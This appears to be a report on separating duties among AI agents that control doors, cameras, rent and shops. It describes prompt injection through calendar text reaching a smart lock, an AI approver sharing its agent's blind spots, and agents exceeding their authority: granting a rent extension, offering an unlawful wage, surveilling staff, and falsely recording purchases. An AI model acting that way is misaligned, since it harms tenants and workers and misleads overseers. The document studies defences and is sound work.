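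Each tool gets five labels. The first is LOCAL, EXTERNAL or PHYSICAL, depending on whether the tool acts on the local computer, an external service or the physical world. The others cover the type of action, its sensitivity, whether the tool's results contain personal data, and whether those results could contain hostile text. A tool that unlocks a door is PHYSICAL and highly sensitive. A tool that reads calendar events is EXTERNAL, and nobody has checked its results for hostile text.

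SEAgent records which tools and agents have passed information to one another during a task. Before each new action it compares that record with its rules, which can allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. If no rule matches, it allows the action. The main rule against planted text is

unchecked external source → … → sensitive tool that changes or does something: refuse.

Under this rule, an agent that has read the calendar could not unlock the door in the same task. It also could not carry out a user's genuine request to check when their last meeting ends and schedule the heating around it, because Ji and colleagues label the tool for scheduling home devices as highly sensitive. An operator could write narrower rules based on the details of a command, but somebody would have to maintain them.

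The results on security are strong. InjecAgent and AgentDojo are collections of test attacks on agents, and API-Bank is a set of ordinary tasks.

| Test | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: attacks aimed at physical harm, through tool results | 21.8% succeed | 0% |
| InjecAgent: the same aim, through a poisoned database | 80.0% succeed | 0% |
| AgentDojo: all attacks | 39.1% succeed | 0% |
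| API-Bank: tasks with one tool | 70.3% correct | 74.7% |
| API-Bank: tasks with two tools | 79.3% correct | 71.3% |
| API-Bank: tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% correct | 67.9% |

SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues say labelling Wikipedia as trusted would solve this, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change would also make the agent vulnerable again to text planted there.

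The API-Bank figures in the table come from tests without SEAgent's memory, which carries information from one request to the next. With the memory on, SEAgent's average correctness was 68.3 per cent, compared with 73.0 for the unprotected agent, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. But on tasks with two tools, SEAgent scored 50.0 per cent, compared with 74.4. One-tool tasks also took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8, a delay that someone waiting for a light to turn on would notice.

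The tests provide little evidence about homes. Only 7 of InjecAgent's 80 tools are labeled PHYSICAL. Three belong to a smart lock, one schedules home devices, one moves an indoor robot and two control traffic lights. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, workplace chat and travel. Ji and colleagues describe one case where an untrusted web-browsing agent asked a lock agent to open a door and SEAgent refused the request.

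None of the four rules tested uses the PHYSICAL label. They rely mainly on sensitivity, which is harder to judge. When a language model and people labelled the InjecAgent tools separately, they agreed completely on what each tool acts on but least often on how sensitive it is. A wrong label could let an attack through, so the zero success rates hold only for correctly labelled tools.

### Whether confirmations defeat the purpose

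People use an assistant to avoid doing things themselves, and one that keeps asking for permission saves them little effort. Christodorescu and colleagues describe consent as fundamentally at odds with agency, because an agent can do more with more access, while least privilege restricts that access. Vendors also compete on convenience. Google advertises that commands to lights and plugs run up to 1.5 seconds faster, and speaking a PIN probably takes longer than the time saved.

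Wen replied in Wired that some things "should not be fully automated" and that users should be "in the loop". Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had earlier found related weaknesses in Gemini, said more narrowly that people would not want a stranger's email to turn on their heating or open a window unless they had approved such an action in advance under certain conditions. His exception leaves room for automation, since a resident could let the assistant adjust the heating from the calendar but never let it open a door.

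The inconvenience of a confirmation depends on how often it appears. Most household commands concern lights, music and timers, which need no PIN under Google's rules, and few people unlock a door by voice more than several times a day. Nassi and colleagues recommend adding a confirmation only after the assistant has read outside material, so a resident who just asks for the lights would notice no difference. These replies are persuasive for locks, where a mistake can let a stranger into the home, but weaker for tasks that routinely start with an email.

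Confirmation also works only if the user notices a bad request. Nassi and colleagues warn against relying on users, most of whom are not security experts, though their own defences rely on users to confirm actions. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* advises users to be careful with content from unknown people, but someone who asks for the day's appointments may not know that a stranger added one. Residents can judge a prompt to unlock the front door more easily because they usually know whether they asked to unlock it, though some may still approve out of habit.

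Ji and colleagues offer a way to reduce the number of prompts. When SEAgent prompts the user about an action, the user can refuse it, allow it once or always allow that pattern. Always allowing a pattern, however, removes the second party from every later request of the same kind. Their tests don't show how people would use this option, because all four rules blocked actions instead of prompting the user.

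## Apartment agents that take complaints, book repairs and arrange entry

ButterflyMX, which makes door-entry systems for apartment buildings, is testing an AI agent that takes residents' repair requests, writes the work orders and helps technicians get in. The company promises that managers will stay in control, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether a person must approve each door code. Duties can also be too disconnected, as they were in Raleigh, North Carolina, where a tenant received an email in November 2026, apparently from her landlord's AI assistant, accepting a later date for her overdue rent. She lost her apartment eleven days before that date.

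### From complaint to door code

In *Making Property Maintenance Simple with the ButterflyMX Maintenance Agent (Beta)*, the company's chief executive, Rudenstine, presents the agent as a way to reduce paperwork. In a company survey, 57 per cent of property managers reported spending more than ten hours a week on maintenance, though Rudenstine doesn't say how many managers responded. He writes that much of this time goes on messages and scheduling.

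A resident reports a fault by text, voice note or photo, in the same app that opens the building's doors. The agent turns the report into a work order, categorizes it and routes it. The technician can then receive a time-limited credential tied to that order. Rudenstine writes that access can start when it is needed and end automatically when the work is complete.

Under ButterflyMX's set-up instructions, staff first activate the residents who may send requests. Someone with administrator credentials enters each technician's name and phone number, according to *How to add a technician for Maintenance Requests*. Once a request has a technician, a manager can schedule the visit. Alternatively, an AI caller can "autonomously" contact the technician and confirm the next free slot, according to *How to manage Maintenance Requests as a Property Manager*. The software then notifies the resident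 and the technician, and gives the technician a code tied to the order.

| Step | What ButterflyMX states | What the announcement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The resident sends it and can see when it has been reviewed | Whether a person or the agent reviews it |
| Work order | The agent writes and routes it, and managers can review it | Which orders a manager must review |
| Technician | An administrator adds technicians, and a manager can assign one | Whether the agent can also assign one |
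| Appointment | The manager or the AI caller arranges it | What happens if the resident objects |
| Door code | It is time-limited and tied to the order | Whether a person approves each code |
| Completion | The technician can mark the visit as resolved | Whether anyone else confirms it |

For the technician, a code tied to a work order is much closer to least privilege than a master key, because it could remove nearly all of the access that repairs never use. A reviewer could also compare the door log with the work orders, since each entry should match a flat, a technician and an appointment.

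The technician has less access, but whoever issues the codes can still open every flat that has a connected lock. Tying each code to a work order restrains the issuer only if someone else has approved the order. The work order could serve as Sandhu's voucher, but if the agent writes the order and the order releases the code, nobody else has approved the entry.

Two features of the set-up provide some separation. Requests come from residents whom the staff have activated, whereas anyone with a Gemini user's email address could send a calendar invitation. An administrator also decides which technicians are in the system, so if the agent cannot add names itself, a resident who deceived it could bring in only somebody the office already knew. That wouldn't help against an insider. The maintenance worker whom the sheriff blamed for Miya Marcano's death was on the staff and would presumably have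 been in the system.

The technician opens a web portal from a text message, without a separate account, and ButterflyMX says they can mark the appointment as resolved there. If doing so ends the access, the technician decides how long it lasts, at least up to the time limit. A resident who tries the tap could confirm the repair more reliably, but could not end the access promptly if they were at work until six. The fixed time limit is therefore a more important safeguard than confirmation by either person.

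It is also unclear whether a code opens the flat as well as the building. Rudenstine refers to both building and unit access, while the portal offers a "visitor pass" for the building. If a flat has an ordinary metal lock, the pass only lets the technician into the hallway, and a resident or staff member still has to open the flat. Older buildings may therefore involve a second person in granting entry without having planned to, and may lose that safeguard when the landlord installs a smart lock.

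### Whether a person approves each code

Rudenstine writes that managers "remain in control" and can "step in whenever their expertise is needed". This gives managers a veto, but only if they are watching, and the technician gets in if they don't respond. Under the nuclear concurrence clause, nothing happens until the second operator agrees, so a similar rule for apartments would keep the technician out until a manager approved the entry.

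In the help pages, the entry code comes after the appointment, so scheduling the visit may release the code, though the pages don't confirm this. If a manager always assigns the technician first, that assignment could serve as approval, because a person would have looked at the request and chosen who should go. But a manager picking a plumber from a menu may be considering who is available, and not whether anyone should enter the apartment while the resident is out.

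Rudenstine also writes that the agent brings managers in "when a decision or exception requires their attention". On this description, the agent helps decide which cases a person sees. That is a weak arrangement against deception, because a complaint that misleads the agent about the need for a repair may well also look routine to it. Suppose that a fraction q of improper requests reaches a manager, who refuses a fraction r of those. If everything else goes through, the share of improper requests stopped is

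qr.

If the manager sees half of the improper requests (q = 0.5) and refuses 90 per cent of those (r = 0.9), the manager stops 45 per cent of the total. If every code went to the manager, q would be 1. The extra volume might make the manager careless, but refusing only 60 per cent of improper requests would still stop more of them than before. With these invented numbers, reviewing every code would be the worse choice only if the manager's refusal rate fell below 45 per cent.

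ButterflyMX's own figures suggest that having a manager approve each entry code would add little work. The company estimates that a manager needs about a minute to schedule an appointment. If approving a code took as long, ten repairs a week would take ten minutes, less than 2 per cent of the ten hours that most managers in its questionnaire said they spend. The company could object that approvals would bring back the work the agent is meant to remove, but the saving comes mostly from automating messages, calls and reminders, and an approval step would leave nearly all of that in place. The objection is stronger for a large landlord with hundreds of repairs a week, whose managers would soon be approving codes out of habit.

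A better objection is that the office's present practice may be worse. Plenty of landlords hand a master key to whoever is on call, and nobody approves each visit. A code that expires after two hours improves on that even if no person approves it, as long as the agent is harder to compromise than the key cabinet. Nobody seems to have published figures that test this for ButterflyMX's agent. Rudenstine promises to measure its effect on workload, response times and the experience of those involved, but he doesn't mention counting improper entries.

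The resident could also be the second party. Automatic notice of an appointment gives residents a chance to spot a visit they didn't request, much as notice of entry does under Miya's Law. Rudenstine lists "Can the technician enter while the resident is away?" among the details the agent tracks, so the system is meant to have the answer. The resident's consent would be a real approval if the lock's software did not activate a code without it. If the answer is only a note on the work order, the agent or the technician could ignore it.

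### Agents that watch the cameras

Other companies have started with cameras. Brivo, which sells access control for commercial and apartment buildings, has a product called Eeva. *Security Company Brivo’s Eeva Aims to Enhance Property Safeguards* (Russo, 2026) describes it as an AI video agent that integrates with the firm's other technology, especially in apartment buildings.

"Integrates" can cover several different permissions. A video agent might only read the door log to find the footage of a particular entry, which would make it a useful reviewer of other people's entries. It might alert a guard who then decides what to do. Or it might lock and unlock doors itself, which would let it act on what it sees with no second party. A landlord can't tell from the word which of these Eeva can do, or where a person has to act, and would need to see the permissions of the agent's account.

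Even read-only access can be too much if one agent has it for both the cameras and the door log, because together they can show when a flat is empty. A home assistant's user is normally monitoring their own home, but in an apartment building the same access covers hundreds of people who did not choose the product.

A landlord could buy both ButterflyMX's agent, which handles complaints and is connected to entry, and a video agent that monitors the hallways. The video agent could then check whether the person who arrived was the technician who had the code. That check loses most of its value if one account or one coordinating model controls both agents.

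### The rent extension in Raleigh

Landlords also use AI for conversations unrelated to door access. In *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, Bisaha (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that landlords use chatbots to manage their dealings with tenants, and spoke to a renter who just wanted help from a human. In December 2025, Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh told residents that its AI assistant, Olivia, could handle their questions about rent and maintenance, according to Landymore (2026) in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*.

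The local broadcaster WRAL saw the emails and first reported the story, which other outlets have retold. *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* (Miraflor, 2026) gives the first email and the landlord's later reply. *Was a Raleigh tenant evicted because an AI assistant approved her late* (Sarnowski, 2026) gives the dates of the notice and the eviction. The fullest timeline is in a personal newsletter, *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026). It is a weaker source, but it agrees with the others on these dates.

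| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 November | An email signed by the complex asks when the tenant will pay the $3,934.17 she owes. She proposes the end of the month, and the reply accepts 30 November. |
| 16 November | She receives an eviction notice. |
| 19 November | She tries to challenge the eviction at the county courthouse, but loses the apartment the same day. |
| 20 November | A spokesperson for the complex says the owners are gathering information. |
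| 24 November | The spokesperson says she already knew of the pending eviction and that a payment arrangement would not change it. |

The acceptance read, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." The tenant does not dispute that she owed the rent, but she says the landlord should have honoured the date.

The tenant says that when she confronted the leasing office, an employee told her that Olivia had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. According to DRMahfouz, as of 20 November the property had not publicly confirmed this, or said whether Olivia had authority to approve extensions or whether any employee had read the exchange before the eviction went ahead. Landymore writes that the landlord claimed the assistant had acted without the landlord's knowledge, but this seems to rest on the tenant's memory of the employee's remark.

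The emails leave some doubt about who wrote them. Olivia's messages normally carry a label identifying them as AI, but these had none. The label may have failed, or a person may have written or edited the messages. The signature, "Colony Townhome Apartments", identifies the business but not the person or agent that sent the email, which is the same problem as with Verkada's shared accounts. The landlord's records could presumably settle the question.

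The landlord confirmed on 24 November that there was a court order, and Miraflor quotes the spokesperson as saying that "a payment arrangement would not change the court-ordered lockout". The eviction came eleven days after the email, which is little time for a filing, a hearing and a judgment, so the case was probably under way when the email went out. If so, one part of the business was asking the tenant when she would like to pay while another was arranging to evict her.

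The landlord's best defence is that the email only recorded when some money would arrive and did not affect the eviction. A tenant in arrears is unlikely to read it that way, since few people would agree on a date to pay rent for a home they expected to lose first. No court appears to have decided whether the email created an enforceable agreement. On 2 December, *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) described the tenant as still fighting the eviction.

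### Disclosure and liability

Jim Burgin, a North Carolina state senator, told WRAL that the emails should have disclosed the use of AI. He has tried for three years to introduce a "Bot Bill" that would require such disclosure, but it has not advanced. He also said that "notification is one thing, and I think liability is another".

A label might have prompted the tenant to phone the office and ask for a person, but she still would not have known whether the assistant was allowed to accept a date. The landlord had announced that Olivia dealt with rent questions, and the message came from the landlord's side, so a tenant could reasonably trust a labelled acceptance too. Relying on disclosure also means that the tenant has to discover the mistake, although she knows least about how the office works.

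Liability would put the cost on the landlord, who can see both the emails and the court file. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. DRMahfouz notes that the ruling doesn't determine the law in North Carolina. The harm also differs, because an airline can refund a fare but a tenant who has already moved into a hotel can't easily get the lost weeks back.

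Under automatic liability, however, any date an assistant accepted could stop an eviction, so tenants would have a reason to talk it into accepting one. An assistant that can be misled about a repair can also be misled about rent. Landlords would then want a person to approve each extension before the assistant confirms it. That is probably the right result, since extensions are few compared with ordinary questions about rent, and a tenant can wait a day for an answer.

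However, software can block a door code more easily than a promise. Issuing a code takes a specific command, which the lock's software can refuse until someone approves it. An assistant can grant an extension on the rent with one sentence in an ordinary email, so taking away its access to the rent ledger would not have prevented this email. The landlord would have to restrict what the assistant may write about payment dates, or hold such messages for a person to read.

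### Why separate duties need a shared record

The Raleigh complex had separated its duties in the narrow sense that no single party controlled the whole process. Whoever wrote the emails could discuss payment but seemingly could not stop an eviction, and those who carried out the eviction seem to have acted without regard to the emails. ButterflyMX's agent raises the opposite concern, because it links the complaint, the work order and the technician's entry in one product.

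The separation in Raleigh did not protect the tenant because nobody compared the two sides' records, or at least nobody acted on the difference. Clark and Wilson's case for dividing a purchase among several people depended on that comparison, since payment has to stop if the delivery is missing. Likewise, the lockout should have been paused once a payment date had been accepted, until someone checked which record was right. Burgin similarly said that somebody should have reviewed the documents before evicting her. A search of the tenant's recent emails would have found the message.

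When a task is divided, the parties have to share information about it. The nuclear rule provides for this by requiring operators in both alarm stations to know how each alarm was resolved.

Sharing everything would undo much of the benefit of least privilege. In Raleigh the assistant's emails mentioned a hole in the tenant's bathroom ceiling, and she has said this helped convince her that a person in the office was writing. The assistant didn't need repair records to accept a payment date, but access to them made its message about rent more believable. The people enforcing a lease likewise need to know which payment date was accepted and who accepted it, but they don't need the tenant's whole correspondence.

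The same gap could open between a repair agent and a lock. Suppose the resident of 4B works nights and asks that nobody come before 2 p.m. The agent agrees, but the AI caller then accepts the plumber's first free slot, at 10 a.m. The door code is valid, tied to a genuine work order and limited to two hours, but the plumber still walks in on someone asleep. Rudenstine names overnight shifts among the things that complicate repairs, so the company is aware of such cases. To prevent this, the agent has to pass its promise to whatever activates the code, and any code that conflicts with the promise has to stay inactive until somebody has asked the resident.

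## Andon Market and Project Vend: AI managers and AI approvers

ButterflyMX promises that property managers will stay in control of its agent. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, instead made an agent the manager. In April 2026 the company opened a gift shop, Andon Market, under an agent called Luna, which hires the staff, watches them through security cameras and writes their work rules. In an earlier experiment, Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic put a second agent in charge of approving a shopkeeping agent's financial decisions. The second agent approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks it shared the first agent's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

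### What Luna controls

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to Ryan, who cites a blog post by the founders, Luna has a company card, a phone number, email and internet access, and can see the staff through the shop's cameras. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some applicants work after one phone call of five to 15 minutes.

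| Matter | What Luna does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand and commissioned a mural | Andon Labs signed the three-year lease |
| Staff | Advertises, interviews, chooses and sets shifts | Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees their pay |
| Stock | Chooses, prices and orders it | Attendants fill the shelves and serve customers |
| Dismissal | Recommends it | Andon Labs reviews the recommendation and carries it out |

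The company promised in its launch post that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", then added "For now" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The legal arrangement therefore separates one duty, firing employees, from the rest of the manager's job.

Most other decisions have no second party. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art deals and changes to employees' schedules, and states that no human approved them first. An agent's description of its own authority is weak evidence. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, citing NBC News. But the shop's mistakes suggest that nobody was checking orders. Luna bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare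 999 on sale.

Lichtenberg describes Andon Labs' businesses as dividing work between a lead agent and sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Since the sub-agents answer to the lead agent, they are no more separate than the specialised agents under Gemini's coordinating model.

Giving one agent so many jobs also leaves the shop unable to make sales when the agent stops working. Two doctors who visited in June found Luna offline, and the attendant couldn't sell them anything because nobody had authorised staff to take payment. They spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email. In an apartment building, a similar failure could leave a resident waiting outside, so office staff need a way to issue a code without the agent.

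### The camera and the handbook

During a quiet hour, Luna saw through the cameras that an employee was using a phone. It then tightened the staff handbook's rules on phone use during shifts. PYMNTS reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, called the moment "dystopian".

Luna collected the evidence, judged it and made a rule for the whole staff, and the published accounts don't mention anyone who had to approve it. A camera can show that an employee has a phone out but not what is on the screen, and the employee might have been reading a message from Luna, which emails its staff. If Luna had needed to send its proposed rule to a person first, that person could have asked the employee what happened, or asked whether a phone in an empty shop did any harm.

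The ADT technician and the Ring employees watched customers for their own gratification. Luna, as far as anyone has reported, used the cameras to run the shop, so a rule that allows viewing only for business purposes, like the one Ring adopted for its engineers, would not have stopped it. The agent would need to either report what it sees to a person who writes the rules or write the rules without access to the footage.

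Many small shopkeepers watch their staff and set the rules themselves, and few people would want a second signature on a policy about phones, so the rule itself probably doesn't need one. The comparison is less convincing for the monitoring, because a shopkeeper looks up from time to time, while software can examine images all day and turn far more small lapses into rules. An apartment agent with hallway cameras and authority over the house rules could do the same to residents where they live.

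In practice, Luna seems to have supervised lightly. One part-time employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "a damn near non-entity" as a boss and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. The OECD entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists employee surveillance among the shop's harms, but an AI system generated the entry and it isn't the organisation's official view.

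Andon Labs does not appear to have removed Luna's access to the cameras. In mid-August The Next Web still listed them among the tools Luna uses to run the shop. But the model behind Luna has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it used when the shop opened. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows a screen in the shop that identifies Luna as Claude Fable 5.2. A more capable model may well be better at using a camera, including in harmful ways, so an owner has reason to review an agent's permissions whenever its model changes, even if its name and accounts stay the same.

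### A dismissal that people began and finished

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. At the employee's rate of lateness, the third late arrival would have come around the fourth shift. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of its policy and taken no action on the employee's contract. A simple counter in the scheduling software would have applied the rule automatically.

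Luna's instructions were also easy to ignore. Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Luna could object to the purchase but not block it, which a spending limit on the card could have done.

The dismissal began when people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

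That sequence formally involved two parties, but the reviewers were from the company that had raised the question, and the wording of the question hinted at the answer. Barmann thought Luna seemed to have been led to its decision. The review could also let through a lawful but mistaken decision, since Petersson said the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical one. In this case, a more independent reviewer would probably have agreed with the decision, because the handbook was clear and the lateness extreme.

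Luna's next recommendation was a better test of the review. Luna proposed a replacement who had missed the first scheduled interview and may have been under-qualified, and Andon Labs thought the proposal came too quickly. Petersson has also warned that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that people may not want such models to be able to fire them. He did not think Luna had been ruthless in this case, since a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

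### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

Andon Labs' reviewers are people. Having a second AI agent approve the first one's decisions would be cheaper, and some coding tools already work this way. Anthropic tried this with Andon Labs in Project Vend, a real business in Anthropic's offices where an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to employees. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free items.

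Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash told Claudius that "All financial decisions require CEO approval" and that margins must not fall below 50 per cent.

| Measure | After the chief executive arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
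| Requests for leniency refused | More than 100 |
| Requests for leniency approved | About eight times the number refused |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Seymour Cash, the chief executive, had largely replaced discounts with refunds and credits, which gave up the revenue entirely, so the first two rows make its results look better than they were. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour Cash. A building would have the same problem if a second agent had to approve every door code but not remote unlocking, because the first agent could unlock doors remotely instead.

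The experiment had no control group, so it can't isolate the second agent's effect. Claudius now had better instructions from Anthropic and could see what it had paid for each item, and staff had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. These changes probably caused some of the fall in discounts.

Seymour Cash failed in ways that a refusal rate doesn't measure. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and neither agent saw a problem. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", encouraging each other even though Seymour Cash was meant to be supervising. Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer instructions.

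Having a boss also let Claudius pass responsibility to someone else. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security officer job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire, it replied that the chief executive would have had to approve the offer anyway. The two offices in the Nidal Hasan case made a similar assumption, each thinking the other was monitoring him, and the results were far worse.

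An approver also provides no protection if the agent can be wrong about who the approver is. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, staff persuaded Claudius that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to restore Seymour Cash to the post. For a door lock, the list of approvers belongs in the access software, where a conversation with the agent can't change it.

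### Whether two models make separate mistakes

Anthropic attributes much of the trouble to Seymour Cash having the same deficiencies as Claudius, which it says "makes sense, given that they're the same underlying model". It also suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like friends who want to be nice. If so, a customer's sad story would appeal to both agents for the same reason.

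If two AI approvers each accept one bad request in a hundred and err independently, both will accept the same bad request one time in 10,000, as with two human operators. Seymour Cash approved eight-ninths of requests. If the second approver accepts that share of the bad requests the first lets through, both accept about one in 112, which is hardly better than a single approver. The comparison is rough because some of the requests Seymour Cash approved were presumably reasonable, and its approval rate for bad ones could be lower.

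Broader measurements also suggest that language models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

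*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This would make a model a lenient approver for similar models, since it would tend to find their reasoning sound. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

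Both papers mostly measured answers to test questions, and both predate the models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents wrongly agree to open a door, which is different from agreeing on a wrong answer in an exam. Deliberate deception could make the overlap in errors worse, because an attacker can take a story that worked on one agent and try it on the next. In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, Stern (2025) recounts how Wall Street Journal reporters, whom Anthropic had invited to attack the shop, deceived Claudius and then Seymour Cash, and the machine gave everything away.

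Newer agents may be harder to fool. In mid-2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper and refused to buy firearms, Lichtenberg reports. But Vendo wrote in its notes that it had bought items when it had not. An approver that relied on those notes would have repeated the error, even if it was good at rejecting forged letters.

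### Different models, different information and fixed rules

An owner could choose an approving model from another company. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, which supports this choice, but overlapping errors among the most accurate models limit the benefit. The second model must also have the power to refuse. Luna originally used Anthropic's Claude for text and Google's Gemini for voice, but neither model checked the other's decisions.

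Giving the approver different information seems more promising. Anthropic found that one of its most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. It was still the same kind of model, but it now had evidence that the customer hadn't supplied. In a building, the approver could receive the flat number, the appointment and the resident's own answer from the app, without reading the complaint or the repair agent's summary. Text planted in the complaint then couldn't reach the approver directly, though someone who had taken over the resident's account could still mislead the approver.

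Anthropic also added a third agent, Clothius, to design and order custom clothing, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic thinks this worked better than adding the chief executive partly because the roles were distinct. But Clothius took over part of Claudius's work and did not approve its decisions, so Clothius's success is stronger evidence for specialisation than for AI approvers.

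Fixed rules avoid the shared weakness, because ordinary software can't be persuaded. The 50 per cent margin was only an instruction in a message, and both agents could forget it or make exceptions. If the checkout had blocked any price below that margin, persuading the agents would not have got a customer a lower price. SEAgent's fixed rules similarly blocked every test attack, provided that its tools were labelled correctly. But fixed rules also block reasonable exceptions, such as a discount on a damaged item, so someone has to be able to grant them.

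In Project Vend, Anthropic never gave Claudius a payment interface, so the agent had to ask a human before buying anything, even if Seymour Cash had approved it. At Andon Market, Luna has a company card and can order without anyone's agreement. The worst result so far seems to be a large stock of toilet covers, which the shop can sell or return. But if an agent gives a door code to the wrong person, the landlord can't undo that person's visit.

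## Measuring who can act alone in today's agent systems

Claudius and Luna had similar jobs but different powers to act alone. In September 2026, researchers published a way to measure such differences and applied it to three coding tools. They found that the name of a setting is a poor guide to what an agent can do alone, and that adding an agent often adds another party that can act alone, rather than one whose agreement is required. Other studies found that when a system asks a person for approval, the person usually gives it. All of this evidence comes from software tasks, such as editing files, running programs and handling email, and none from controlling doors or cameras.

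### The smallest group that can bring something about

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from outcomes instead of permissions. An outcome is a result that matters, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, the paper examines which principals could bring it about together. A group is sufficient if the system's rules let its members produce the outcome without anyone else. A sufficient group is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient, so a colleague who only watches belongs to no minimal group.

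Their example is a bank that owes a client compensation.

| Arrangement | Minimal group | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| The case handler has no access to payments | None | The bank cannot pay |
| The case handler can pay directly | Handler | 1 |
| The handler can only request a payment, and a reviewer can only approve it | Handler and reviewer | 2 |

Giving the handler access to payments increases what the bank can do. Adding the reviewer leaves that unchanged but increases the number of people who must take part. Chen and colleagues measure the two separately. Suppose a list contains N outcomes and the system can bring about K of them. For each of those K, let m(x) be the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome x. Then

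System Authority: v = K / N

Authority Separation: m̄ = (sum of m(x) over the K outcomes) / K.

If compensation is the only outcome on the list, the first bank has v = 0 and no value for m̄. The second has v = 1 and m̄ = 1, and the third has v = 1 and m̄ = 2.

The smallest group sets m(x), however many stricter routes exist. If a property manager can issue a door code alone, m(x) for the code is 1, even if the repair agent needs the security desk's agreement every time. A third measure describes each principal's position. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal group for x that includes principal p. Then

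Principal Authority: a(p) = (1/N) × sum of 1/d(p, x) over all N outcomes.

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other party, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute. For the door code, the manager scores 1, and the agent and the security desk score 1/2 each. The scores add up to 2 because each measures what one party can do, not its share of a fixed total.

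The paper works through a real case with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs in a sandbox, a barrier that the computer's operating system puts around a program to limit what it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a separate approval policy controls when the agent must stop and ask the user. In the setting called Ask, the assistant can bring about 318 of 599 outcomes alone and 279 only with the user's approval. The other two are impossible. Its score is therefore

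(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 ≈ 0.764.

The user scores (279/2) / 599 ≈ 0.233, with no credit for the 318 outcomes that the assistant can reach without asking.

### Thirteen settings of three coding tools

Chen and colleagues drew up the 599 outcomes to cover files, running programs, networks, user accounts, software releases, databases and business records. They then studied the code of Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, ran the operations in test environments, and compared 13 settings. They supplied the approvals themselves, so the results show whose approval each setting requires, but not how often an approver would refuse.

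| Setting | One party | Two parties | Three parties | Not possible | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, and Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode Build, and OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
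| Gemini Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
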